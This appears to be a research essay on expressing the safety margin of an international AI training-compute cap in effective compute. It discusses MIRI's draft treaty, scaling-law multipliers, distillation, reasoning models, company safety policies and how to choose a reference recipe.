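# Effective compute as the unit for the safety margin of an AI training-compute cap

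## Compute caps, safety margins and the effect of better algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train an AI model. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any one model. Since 2023, several groups have drafted international treaties around such a cap, hoping to stop anyone from building AI that could cause a catastrophe. The cap needs a safety margin between the largest training run it permits and the smallest run that could be dangerous. This margin shrinks over time because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, which let developers produce the same model with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by expressing a training run as the number of operations that a fixed, older method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

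### Why treaties would cap compute

FLOP here always means a count of computing steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this count to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. A count of 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion steps, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many. There is less agreement about which steps to include. Most published figures cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a language model learns to predict text, while the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

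Drafters would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but they cap training compute because nobody knows those capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be too late, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why a finished model is hard to contain. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, its files copy as easily as any others, and a state that deleted every copy might have no way to prove it. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check it from outside. Compute also tracks cost, so a cap need not affect students and small firms.

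Scaling laws are the basis for linking compute to capability. To find one, a developer trains a series of small models with the same recipe and measures each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it did not see in training. The recipe is everything about training except the amount of compute: the architecture, the optimizer, the data, and the division of compute between a larger model and more text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and a simple formula fits the measurements, commonly L = E + A/C^b, where L is loss, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are fitted constants. Companies use such curves to forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones.

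A treaty drafter can't read a danger level directly off the curve of loss against compute, because loss has no practical meaning until someone ties it to tasks that matter. Capability also changes less smoothly than loss. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. The curve also applies to only one training method. A better architecture or cleaner data changes its constants, so that less compute (C) gives the same loss (L).

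### The margin in MIRI's example agreement

The safety margin is the compute at which danger begins divided by the compute the cap permits. If danger begins at 10^25 FLOP and the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 10.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and be open to monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which is training after the main text-prediction phase. The draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model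 as post-training. The team estimated that between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them free to download. No treaty could stop people from running the downloadable models, but it could stop large modifications to them. In December, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, named the draft as one of two examples of an international slowdown deal worth negotiating.

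MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. It calls its 10^24 FLOP cap a gamble that this much compute is not enough, given the algorithms and data that exist before the treaty. It also thinks current frontier models may already be close to some of the capabilities it worries about. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI sets the cap below the training compute of models already in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

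The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, has a more practical basis. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to reach it, so hobbyists will not cross it by accident. As a commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post noted, existing laws set much higher thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Those laws impose duties on developers, whereas MIRI's draft would impose a ban.

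The safety margin is the ratio of the danger level to the cap. The cap is exact, but the danger level is a guess, so the ratio could be three or three thousand. It could even be below one, which would mean the cap allows training above the danger level. Scher and colleagues say that a cap of 10^24 FLOP provides "a buffer against algorithmic progress", but they don't say how large the buffer is.

### How better recipes use up a raw margin

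Suppose that the danger level was known to be 10^25 FLOP on the day the treaty took effect, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate MIRI takes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The danger level would then also fall threefold a year, until it reached the fixed cap.

| Years after the treaty takes effect | Danger begins at (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Margin |
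|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 0.4 |

If the compute required for the run the treaty exists to prevent falls by a factor of g each year, a safety margin of M lasts log M / log g years. When the requirement falls threefold a year, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years, so the treaty starts to permit that run early in the third year. Even a hundredfold margin lasts only 4.2 years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, and at 60 the tenfold margin lasts less than seven months.

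Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a median estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Another advance of that size would reduce a tenfold safety margin to 1.4-fold, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might arrive with little notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI systems may take over this kind of research relatively early, which could speed up progress further.

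MIRI's team expects its treaty to take one or two years to come into force. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when the treaty was drafted. That range includes the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which the cap was meant to sit below.

A cap alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, examined how many of them developers could have made under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research and lets monitored runs use only listed techniques. If those restrictions worked perfectly, the safety margin would have to cover only the improvement made before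 the treaty. The choice of unit for the margin matters more if algorithms keep improving despite the restrictions.

The draft allows the cap to be lowered. The head of the treaty's technical body can change it at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China, the council's founding members, each hold a veto. Every correction for better algorithms is therefore a new political decision, and on the figures above the parties would need one about every year to keep the safety margin from shrinking.

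### The case for effective compute

The proposal would express the safety margin in effective compute. The treaty would name a permanent reference recipe for training. Every other recipe has a multiplier, which is how many times more compute the reference recipe would need to match its results. For example, a recipe that needs half as much compute as the reference has a multiplier of two. Effective compute is raw training compute times this multiplier.

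Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP of effective compute and the danger level is 10^25 under the reference recipe, so the safety margin is a factor of ten. Some years later, a developer has a recipe with a multiplier of five. It can now reach the danger level with 2 × 10^24 raw operations, but the cap permits it only 2 × 10^23. The margin is still a factor of ten, and the parties did not have to renegotiate the cap because the raw limit fell as the recipe improved.

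The drafter of a raw compute cap has to combine a guess about how much caution the world wants and a guess about how fast algorithms will improve into one number. Other governments can't tell how much of the number reflects each guess. Effective compute separates the two, so states negotiate the safety margin once and then only have to measure algorithmic progress.

A cap on effective compute also forbids fewer harmless training runs than a cap on raw compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a raw cap must start with a ninetyfold margin to have a tenfold margin left after two years, so it forbids a lot of harmless training in the first months. An effective cap could start with a tenfold margin and keep it. MIRI concedes that setting the threshold too low forgoes a huge amount of value.

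A reference recipe could also make scaling laws more useful for setting thresholds. MIRI says they are of little use for this now because they assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are changing fast. A reference recipe keeps both fixed, so if analysts ever learned how capability grows with compute under that recipe, the treaty could keep using the result without it going out of date.

Measuring the safety margin in effective compute does not show how much compute is dangerous, so a cap set ten times below the danger level still depends on a guess about that level. The scheme also assumes that each training recipe has a single multiplier for converting actual compute into effective compute. This is doubtful, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that measured gains depend strongly on how much compute the developer uses and on which model serves as the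 reference.

### What treaty proposals use now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Yet the published proposals count raw operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which leave the threshold open. The four that set one are MIRI's draft, the "Pause Button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

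| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

None of these is stated in effective compute. MIRI's text uses the phrase "effective computing capacity", but to mean the combined speed of a group of chips. The thousandfold spread between the bans gives a fair idea of how little anyone knows about where danger begins.

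Earlier drafts took the same approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set its ban at 10^24 FLOP and provided for a yearly conference to review that number to account for better algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists further thresholds in plain FLOP and one proposal that defines its limits by level of risk, without a number. Barnett, writing in August 2026, still bases the threshold on raw training compute and says that it must come down as algorithms improve.

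Proposals for domestic rules have taken a different approach. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, also from August 2026, would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and for safety research. The government would adjust those shares with the help of a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names effective compute as the metric that captures gains in algorithmic efficiency, though only in an appendix. Among the treaty proposals, Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to the idea without using the term. They expect innovation to make any fixed threshold obsolete, and they would adjust theirs whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. An effective-compute multiplier is based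 on the same comparison. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which evaluations should define "a given level of performance", and they want a substantial safety margin to cover errors in evaluation too until the science improves.

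## What a definition of effective compute must specify

### The multiplier as a function

A recipe's multiplier can change with the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines it as a function of compute, f. If a reference recipe reaches a certain level of performance with C operations, the new recipe reaches the same level with C/f(C). A single multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C.

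Suppose that f is 2 at 10^20 FLOP and grows tenfold whenever C grows ten-thousandfold.

| Reference recipe uses (FLOP) | f | New recipe needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 | 6.3 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| 10^24 | 20 | 5 × 10^22 |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, a developer with the new recipe may use 10^24/20, or 5 × 10^22 operations. If the treaty's inspectors had tested the recipe only at 10^20 FLOP, because small runs cost less, and had recorded a multiplier of 2, they would allow 5 × 10^23 operations. The reference recipe would need about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model. If danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, the developer could use up the entire tenfold safety margin without breaking a rule.

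A single value of f holds at every scale if both recipes follow the scaling law L = E + A/C^b with the same E and b, and differ only in A. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new recipe's curve is then the old one shifted sideways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture to introduce effective compute but warns that it is oversimplified. If the exponents differ, setting the two losses equal shows that f grows in proportion to C^(1 − b₁/b₂), where b₁ is the reference recipe's exponent and b₂ is the new one's. The table above uses b₁ = 0.06 and b₂ = 0.08. Researchers have measured some gains that stay constant with scale and others that change with it.

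If the reference recipe stops improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute will let it match a model above that level, so f has no value and the better model's effective compute is undefined.

The multiplier also applies to the whole recipe, and it can't be reliably calculated by multiplying together separate multipliers for each technique. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared an LSTM, the kind of language model that preceded the transformer, with a modern transformer. The gains from the individual changes multiplied to 21.7, but the complete recipes differed by a factor of only 7.9.

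### Six choices the treaty has to make

Two honest laboratories could report very different multipliers for the same recipe unless the treaty text settles the following.

| Item | What the text must state |
|---|---|
| Reference recipe | The architecture, optimizer, dataset and division of compute, frozen on a given date |
| Performance measure | The held-out text on which to compute loss, or the tests and their weights |
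| Scale of comparison | The amount of reference compute at which to read f |
| Stage | Whether to test the model after pre-training, after post-training, or with tools attached |
| Running-time compute | How much computing the model may do on each test task |
| Operations counted | Which operations belong to the run, including those that other models perform |

The definition must specify how a training run divides its compute between model size and training text. Developers often train a small model on much more text than would give the best performance for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. If the treaty gave such a run the same multiplier as an efficient one, it would overstate how good the model is. The treaty can avoid this by treating the two as different recipes, each with its own multiplier.

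A treaty that measures performance by loss must also specify the text on which loss is measured. Losses on different texts are not comparable, and loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model predicts.

A finished model's effective compute is the compute the reference recipe would need to match its performance. It does not depend on which of the developer's operations are counted, because the multiplier is the reference compute divided by those operations, and effective compute is the multiplier times the same operations. The choice of which operations to count matters before a run, when the developer needs to know how many it may use. That limit is the cap divided by the multiplier, so the multiplier must be calculated from the same kinds of operations that inspectors count against the limit.

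### Distillation, synthetic data and reasoning models

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", shows how much it can matter which compute is counted. An article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind lists three uses of compute: training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the student. Existing policies typically count only the last. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

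If we call that a match and take the teacher's recipe as the reference, DistilBERT's recipe has a multiplier of about 33 when only the student's operations count, and slightly below one when the teacher's training counts too. A treaty could use either figure, as long as the multiplier and the operation count both include the teacher or both exclude it. If a developer reported a multiplier of one, with the teacher included, but counted only the student's operations against the limit, the limit would be more than thirty times too high.

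If the definition counts the teacher's training in full, any student of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before its own training began, which drafters may not want. The definition could instead treat the teacher's outputs as data, and therefore as part of the recipe. The teacher's training would then not be counted, but its benefit would raise the student's multiplier. A student with a better teacher would have a different recipe, so someone would have to measure the multiplier again. This seems the better rule because it also works when the teacher's training compute is unknown.

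Synthetic data raises the same issue in a milder form. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small model that relied heavily on such data, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Including it raises phi-4's total modestly. But the data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and neither rule counts the compute used to train GPT-4o. The boundary between what to count and what to leave out is also getting harder to draw. For example, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

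Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade, makes the choice of performance measure more important. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which probably started from GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its training compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. o1's effective compute would therefore be close to GPT-4o's if measured by loss on ordinary text, but far higher if measured on reasoning tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth ten times as much pre-training compute. A tenfold safety margin could therefore disappear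 without showing up in effective compute measured by text loss.

A reference recipe without reinforcement learning might never reach the newer models' scores, leaving f undefined. So the reference probably needs its own reinforcement-learning stage and a rule for how that stage grows with total compute. Drafters would have little evidence to guide them, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* excludes reinforcement learning from its measurements. They would also have to decide whether to count reward models, the separate models that grade the practice attempts. Training these can require generating millions of answers, and current rules don't count that compute.

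Part of o1's gain came from letting the model think longer before answering. The same weights therefore get different scores, and different effective compute, depending on how long testers let the model think. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI shows that o3, a later OpenAI model, scored much higher when it could use them. A test with a small compute budget would understate what a well-funded user could get from the model.

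### What AI companies wrote into their safety policies

Between 2023 and 2025, three leading AI companies used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic would measure it by tracking how capabilities scale, using, for example, loss on a test set. The company promised to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

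That policy also included a safety margin in effective compute. Anthropic intended its warning tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one round of tests could be scaled up fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set both the testing interval and the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. It described effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute.

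OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever there was a twofold increase in effective compute or a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, points out that OpenAI did not define effective compute. The second trigger is odd because an algorithmic breakthrough should itself increase effective compute. Perhaps OpenAI included it in case its measurement missed a breakthrough.

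By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined effective compute more carefully. A K-fold increase meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times as much training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this during pre-training, on a weighted set of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no metric for post-training, so it treated six months of accumulated improvements as a reason to test again.

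| Item | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe | Training without "improvements", no starting date | Open | A baseline model, unnamed |
| Performance measure | Loss, as an example | Open | Weighted datasets, weights not given |
| Scale of comparison | Open | Open | Open |
| Stage | Calendar for fine-tuning | Calendar for fine-tuning | Pre-training, then calendar |
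| Running-time compute | Open | Open | Open |
| Operations counted | Open | Open | Open |

The companies could tolerate these gaps because each was comparing its new model with its own previous one, and an error meant running a test somewhat early or late. A treaty requires comparing rival states' models with a fixed limit, so an error could lead to a false accusation or let an illegal training run go unnoticed.

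The 2025 policy came close to a cap in one respect. If Anthropic had a model that it could not yet secure to the required standard, it would pause training of any other model that reached the same effective compute. The policy used an existing model where the treaty uses a reference run, so Anthropic did not have to name an absolute level.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because the company's techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from being dangerous. This counts against any precise margin, whether in raw operations or effective compute, because the difficulty was predicting which capabilities further scaling would bring.

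Anthropic has since abandoned the unit too. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, mentions "effective compute" only in the list of past changes. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it does not quantify that phrase. The underlying idea remains in a footnote, which counts a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

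The other two companies have also replaced their early documents. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a version with clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models. Google DeepMind has issued three more versions, the latest in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version. Its framework is still built around capability levels.

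### Larsen's case against the unit

Larsen criticized the company policies partly for being vague, and better drafting would fix that. His other arguments are harder to answer.

He argues that a model's effective compute depends on the benchmark. Letting a model reason step by step, or giving it software that helps it act as an agent, improves its work on real tasks without improving its loss. Effective compute also depends on scale. If the reference recipe's score has nearly stopped improving with scale, a slightly better model could appear to have a million times the effective compute. The unit may also stop making sense as AI moves away from plain language models. A new system might reason better but recall facts less well, which would make it unclear how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match it.

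Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly. A company could promise thorough safety tests after every 5% gain on a simple benchmark. Such a benchmark is cheap to run and less confusing. He concedes that developers can game benchmarks more easily than operation counts. But effective compute also depends on a benchmark, so a developer could make its model do badly on that benchmark and report no increase in effective compute.

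A commenter asked Larsen why anyone should prefer either measure to a plain count of operations. Larsen gave the usual reason, that better algorithms make the plain count a poor guide to risk. But he added that both measures share a weakness, because a fourfold increase might bring dangerous capabilities that the smaller model lacked.

Larsen seems to be right about companies deciding when to run tests, and Anthropic's later policy moved in a similar direction by judging capability without converting it into compute. But a training cap must specify before a run starts how many operations a developer may use. Getting that number from a benchmark score requires working out how much compute each recipe needs to reach the score, and that calculation gives the multiplier. So a treaty that adjusts its advance limit for better recipes needs something like effective compute, with all the dependence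 on benchmarks that Larsen objects to.

Careful drafting can avoid a flat reference curve by requiring tests on which the reference recipe is still improving at the cap. The score of a system that reasons better but remembers less depends on how the tests are weighted. The parties would have to agree on those weights, because careful drafting can't settle them.

### A model clause

The clause below assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute and evaluates the multiplier at that scale, because the limit on operations depends on f only there. The treaty's technical body could afford a run of that size, so it can train the reference model at full scale instead of extrapolating from smaller ones.

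The clause states the running-time budget in operations because a fixed dollar budget would buy more operations each year. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed about $1,000 per attempt at a task in its tests of autonomous capabilities, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. At about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $1,000 buys 10^21 FLOP, so a thousand tasks would use as many operations as the largest permitted training run. The clause allows 10^18 FLOP per task. That is enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to process about five million tokens (word fragments), at two operations per parameter per token.

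> The reference recipe is the code, dataset, tokenizer and training settings in Annex A, as deposited on the date of signature. It includes a reinforcement-learning stage and a rule for dividing compute among model size, training text and reinforcement learning at every scale. A model's performance is its weighted score on the tests in Annex B. The technical body shall choose tests on which the reference recipe's score is still rising at 10^24 FLOP. It shall train the reference model with the reference recipe and 10^24 FLOP. A recipe's multiplier is 10^24 FLOP divided by the technical body's estimate of the fewest operations with which that recipe matches the reference model's performance. Testers shall measure a model after all its training, including post-training, with the tools listed in Annex B. If they test it more than once, the highest score counts. Every model, including the reference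 model, may use up to 10^18 FLOP on each test task. The operations of a training run are those of pre-training and post-training, of training and running reward models, and of generating or filtering data for the run, whoever performs them. The earlier training of a teacher or a data-generating model does not count, but each such model is part of the recipe, and a developer that replaces one has a new recipe. No party shall allow a training run to use more operations than 10^24 FLOP divided by its recipe's multiplier. A model that outperforms the reference model exceeds the cap, however many operations its training used.

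## Choosing the reference recipe and the scale of comparison

The drafters still have to fill Annex A of the model clause with a real recipe. Each recipe's scaling law is a straight line when the irreducible loss E is subtracted and both axes are logarithmic, and a single multiplier can convert compute between two recipes only if their lines are parallel. If the slopes differ, the choice of reference affects how fast algorithms seem to improve and how much protection a "tenfold" margin gives. With equal slopes, changing the reference would only rescale every number in the treaty by the same factor.

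### A modern transformer against an LSTM

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (latest version November 2026), provides the most direct evidence on slopes. The team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and single-layer LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The transformers had now-standard components, and the LSTMs used a strong 2017 design. For each family, the team tuned the learning rate, which sets how far a training step moves the weights, at several model sizes and interpolated it for the rest. They then fitted a line to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

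With the irreducible loss set at 1.9, the fitted curves are:

- modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) = C^0.2796 / 4,175, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The team also fitted a loss curve for a transformer with 2017 components (coefficient 74.9, exponent −0.089), and the same calculation works for that curve.

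| Reference recipe uses (FLOP) | Modern transformer's multiplier against the LSTM | Against the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 10^20 | 93 | 1.6 |
| 10^23 | 645 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 1,230 | 2.4 |

Only the first row falls within the range of the data. The largest runs used about 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the figure of 645 requires extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, and the figure at the cap across nearly seven.

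The treaty also has to specify which recipe's compute the scale measures. The table, like the model clause, uses the reference recipe's compute. If the modern transformer uses 10^23 FLOP instead, the LSTM would need about 7,900 times as much to match it. Both 645 and 7,900 are correct readings of the same two lines.

### How much the extrapolation could be off

The paper's central estimate is that frontier training in 2023 was 3,360 times more efficient than it would have been with the old LSTM recipe. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Changing the exponent without adjusting the coefficient widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, but the resulting curves don't fit the measured losses, so the narrower range is fairer. That range still spans a factor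 of 74, so a tenfold safety margin looks small.

A 25% error in the gap is much larger than the confidence intervals on the fitted exponents, which are at most ±0.001, or about 4% of the gap. The team expects larger errors from the tuning, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss, though varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect than varying the slope.

A single tuning decision can change the multiplier about eightfold. LSTM recipes from 2017 used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. The team turned dropout off, as is usual for transformers with plenty of text, and the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. If a treaty named "the LSTM of 2017" as its reference,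 the multiplier could therefore depend on whether the people who rebuilt it kept dropout, which made sense for the datasets of the time.

The estimate has also changed between versions of the same paper. The November version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 3,360, while the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 for the same period. An annex that had copied the November figure would set limits about half as large as the revised figure implies.

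Experiments at intermediate scales provide a rough check on the extrapolation. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated the transformer's gain at the compute used in 2017 and got 91, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put it at 60. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20 to 50 from the original translation experiments, in which a small transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10^19, and a larger one trained with 2.3 × 10^19 matched a rival trained with 1.2 × 10^21. The comparison is loose because the rivals were not all LSTMs. Still, the gain seems to grow with scale, and extrapolating over two or three orders of magnitude gave an answer within a factor of five of the experimental estimate. Nobody has a comparable check near 10^24 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025),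 which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, suggests that progress may be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but it has too little data to test this and assumes a single rate.

### Progress of 63% a year, or none

The choice of reference can change the apparent speed of progress as well as its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines a series of frontier models that are all mixture-of-experts transformers, which contain many sub-networks and run only a few of them for each token. The multiplier for this series grows by about 63% a year when the reference is an LSTM, but by 0% a year when it is a dense transformer, which runs all its parameters for every token.

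The recipe is the same throughout the series, but the LSTM does worse by comparison as the training budget grows. The zero is partly an assumption, because the team did not train any mixture-of-experts models. It took a constant gain of two from earlier studies and left a proper investigation to future work.

That assumption is probably wrong. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with compute as a power law. Their formula predicted a multiplier above seven at 10^22 FLOP. To test it, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense one with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens, and the final losses differed by less than 0.01. A commenter on a forum post about Gundlach's paper, *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, reads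 another study as showing a threefold gain when one in eight experts is active and a sixfold gain when one in 32 is. The series would therefore improve against a dense reference too, though nobody has worked out by how much per year.

This is less of a problem for a treaty than for a history of AI, because the model clause measures every multiplier at the performance the reference model reaches with 10^24 FLOP. A recipe that doesn't change keeps the same multiplier at that point, whichever reference the drafters choose. The 63% appears only when models get larger every year, which a cap prevents.

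Some of the progress expected to erode a raw cap might therefore not happen if a cap is in place. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two figures from Gundlach's paper for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as frontier training budgets grew, doubling about every seven months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the smaller gain came from replacing the LSTM. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than MIRI's figure of a threefold improvement per year suggests.

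Drafters should be careful with this argument. It rests on pre-training loss, and Forethought concedes that no one has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale. It also works only if the scale-dependent gains that matter appear above the cap, because everyone the treaty covers can use a recipe that helps at 10^23 FLOP.

The choice of reference also affects the margin. If drafters set the cap ten times below the danger level, measured in LSTM operations, a developer with a modern transformer needs only about five times its permitted compute to reach that level, because the transformer's scaling line is steeper.

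### Freezing the rules for scaling up

Two recipes with the same architecture and optimizer can also diverge if they divide compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind repeated the analysis with larger models, including one called Chinchilla, and found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that, by this finding, GPT-3 and other large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size.

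Gundlach's paper derives the resulting multiplier with algebra instead of experiments. It assumes the Chinchilla team's formula for loss is correct, calculates the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and then calculates the least compute that would reach the same loss with the better division. The multiplier is 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 7 at 10^23 and 18 at 10^24. An inspector who compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference, and a fit through runs between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would have predicted that the newer rule does worse than the older one at larger scales.

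The original mistake also came from small experiments. Later studies traced it to small model sizes, leaving some parameters out of the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable.

Annex A therefore needs rules for how every setting changes with model size. For example, researchers disagree about how much Muon, a recent optimizer (the procedure that updates a model's weights during training), improves on AdamW, the usual choice. One group reported a steady twofold speedup. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found a speedup of at most 1.4 times, which shrank as models grew. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Hyperparameter Transfer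 Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and got a consistent speedup of about 1.4 times from Muon and two similar optimizers when they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for each size. With the wrong adjustment, the speedup quickly vanished.

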